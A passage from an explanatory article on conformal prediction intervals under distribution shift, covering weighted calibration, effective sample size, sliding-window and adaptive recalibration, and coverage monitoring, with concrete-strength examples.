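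If the plant raises its share of fly-ash mixes from a tenth to half, a fly-ash mix has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and an ordinary mix has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. A calibration set of 99 mixes, ten of them with fly ash, has a total weight of 99.4, so a new fly-ash mix has 5/104.4 = 4.8% of the overall total. The interval is finite, but q is the largest calibration score. With eight fly-ash mixes instead of ten, the new mix's share would be 5.2% and the interval would be infinite.

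The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many equally weighted points the set is worth. Here it is about 36 instead of 99.

Lawal and colleagues applied this method to their quantile trees, estimating the weights with a classifier trained to tell the old inputs from the new ones. Under the hard shift, the method returned an infinite interval for 85% of the points on average, and for 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. An infinite interval is correct there. Blocks up to 28 days old contain no evidence about how wrong the model will be for blocks a year old, and the true weight of a year-old block is infinite.

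Small effective samples caused refusals after a mild shift too, although the old and new inputs overlapped:

| Dataset | Effective sample size | Share of infinite intervals | Coverage of the finite ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% |
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% |

Better estimates of the weights would not have helped. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights for the mild shift, the exact weights gave infinite intervals for 28% of the points, and the estimated weights did so for 26%.

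Finite intervals can also be unreliable. Under the hard shift, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of the old concrete blocks and covered 67% of those. In the street-sensor and jet-engine data, the relation changed, which breaks the first assumption. The finite intervals still covered 95% and 97%, but that coverage doesn't follow from the theorem, and a larger change in the relation could have gone unnoticed.

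### Adjusting as results arrive

New measurements can contain information that the old calibration set lacked. In tests on real data, Schweizer and colleagues kept a sliding window of recent scores. After each new value of y became known, they added its score, dropped the oldest one and recomputed q.

With a window of 99 scores, q is the 95th smallest, so only four scores are above it. Five new scores larger than all the old ones are enough to raise q to the smallest of the five. With a window of 999 scores, it takes 50 such new scores. A short window reacts faster, but its coverage fluctuates more, as with any small calibration set. The sliding window can't fix poor predictions. On pedestrian counts from a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage varied widely between methods and the scores were among the worst.

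In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the nominal level after each observation. The working miss rate starts at 5%. With a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers it by 0.95 percentage points, which widens later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.05 points. These changes balance only when there are 19 hits for every miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 5% even if the data are not exchangeable. Because this result applies only to the average over time, coverage can still be poor just after a shift. The working rate can also reach zero, which makes the interval infinite.

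An operator can also track the share of recent values that fall inside their intervals. Volkov and colleagues suggest investigating when the coverage of nominal 90% intervals drops below 85%, though they did not measure how often this would raise a false alarm. If the true coverage is 90%, each check of the last 100 independent results has about a 4% chance of raising one.

Recalibration depends on how quickly the true values become known. A forecast of the next hour's wind power can be checked within an hour, while a prediction of concrete strength at 28 days takes four weeks to check.

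However, a small amount of new data can be enough. A builder whose networks were trained on young concrete can crush 19 randomly chosen one-year-old blocks and take the largest score as q. Intervals for further one-year-old blocks from the same source then have 95% marginal coverage, however badly the networks extrapolate. But the intervals may be very wide, and their coverage varies from one set of 19 blocks to another, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.
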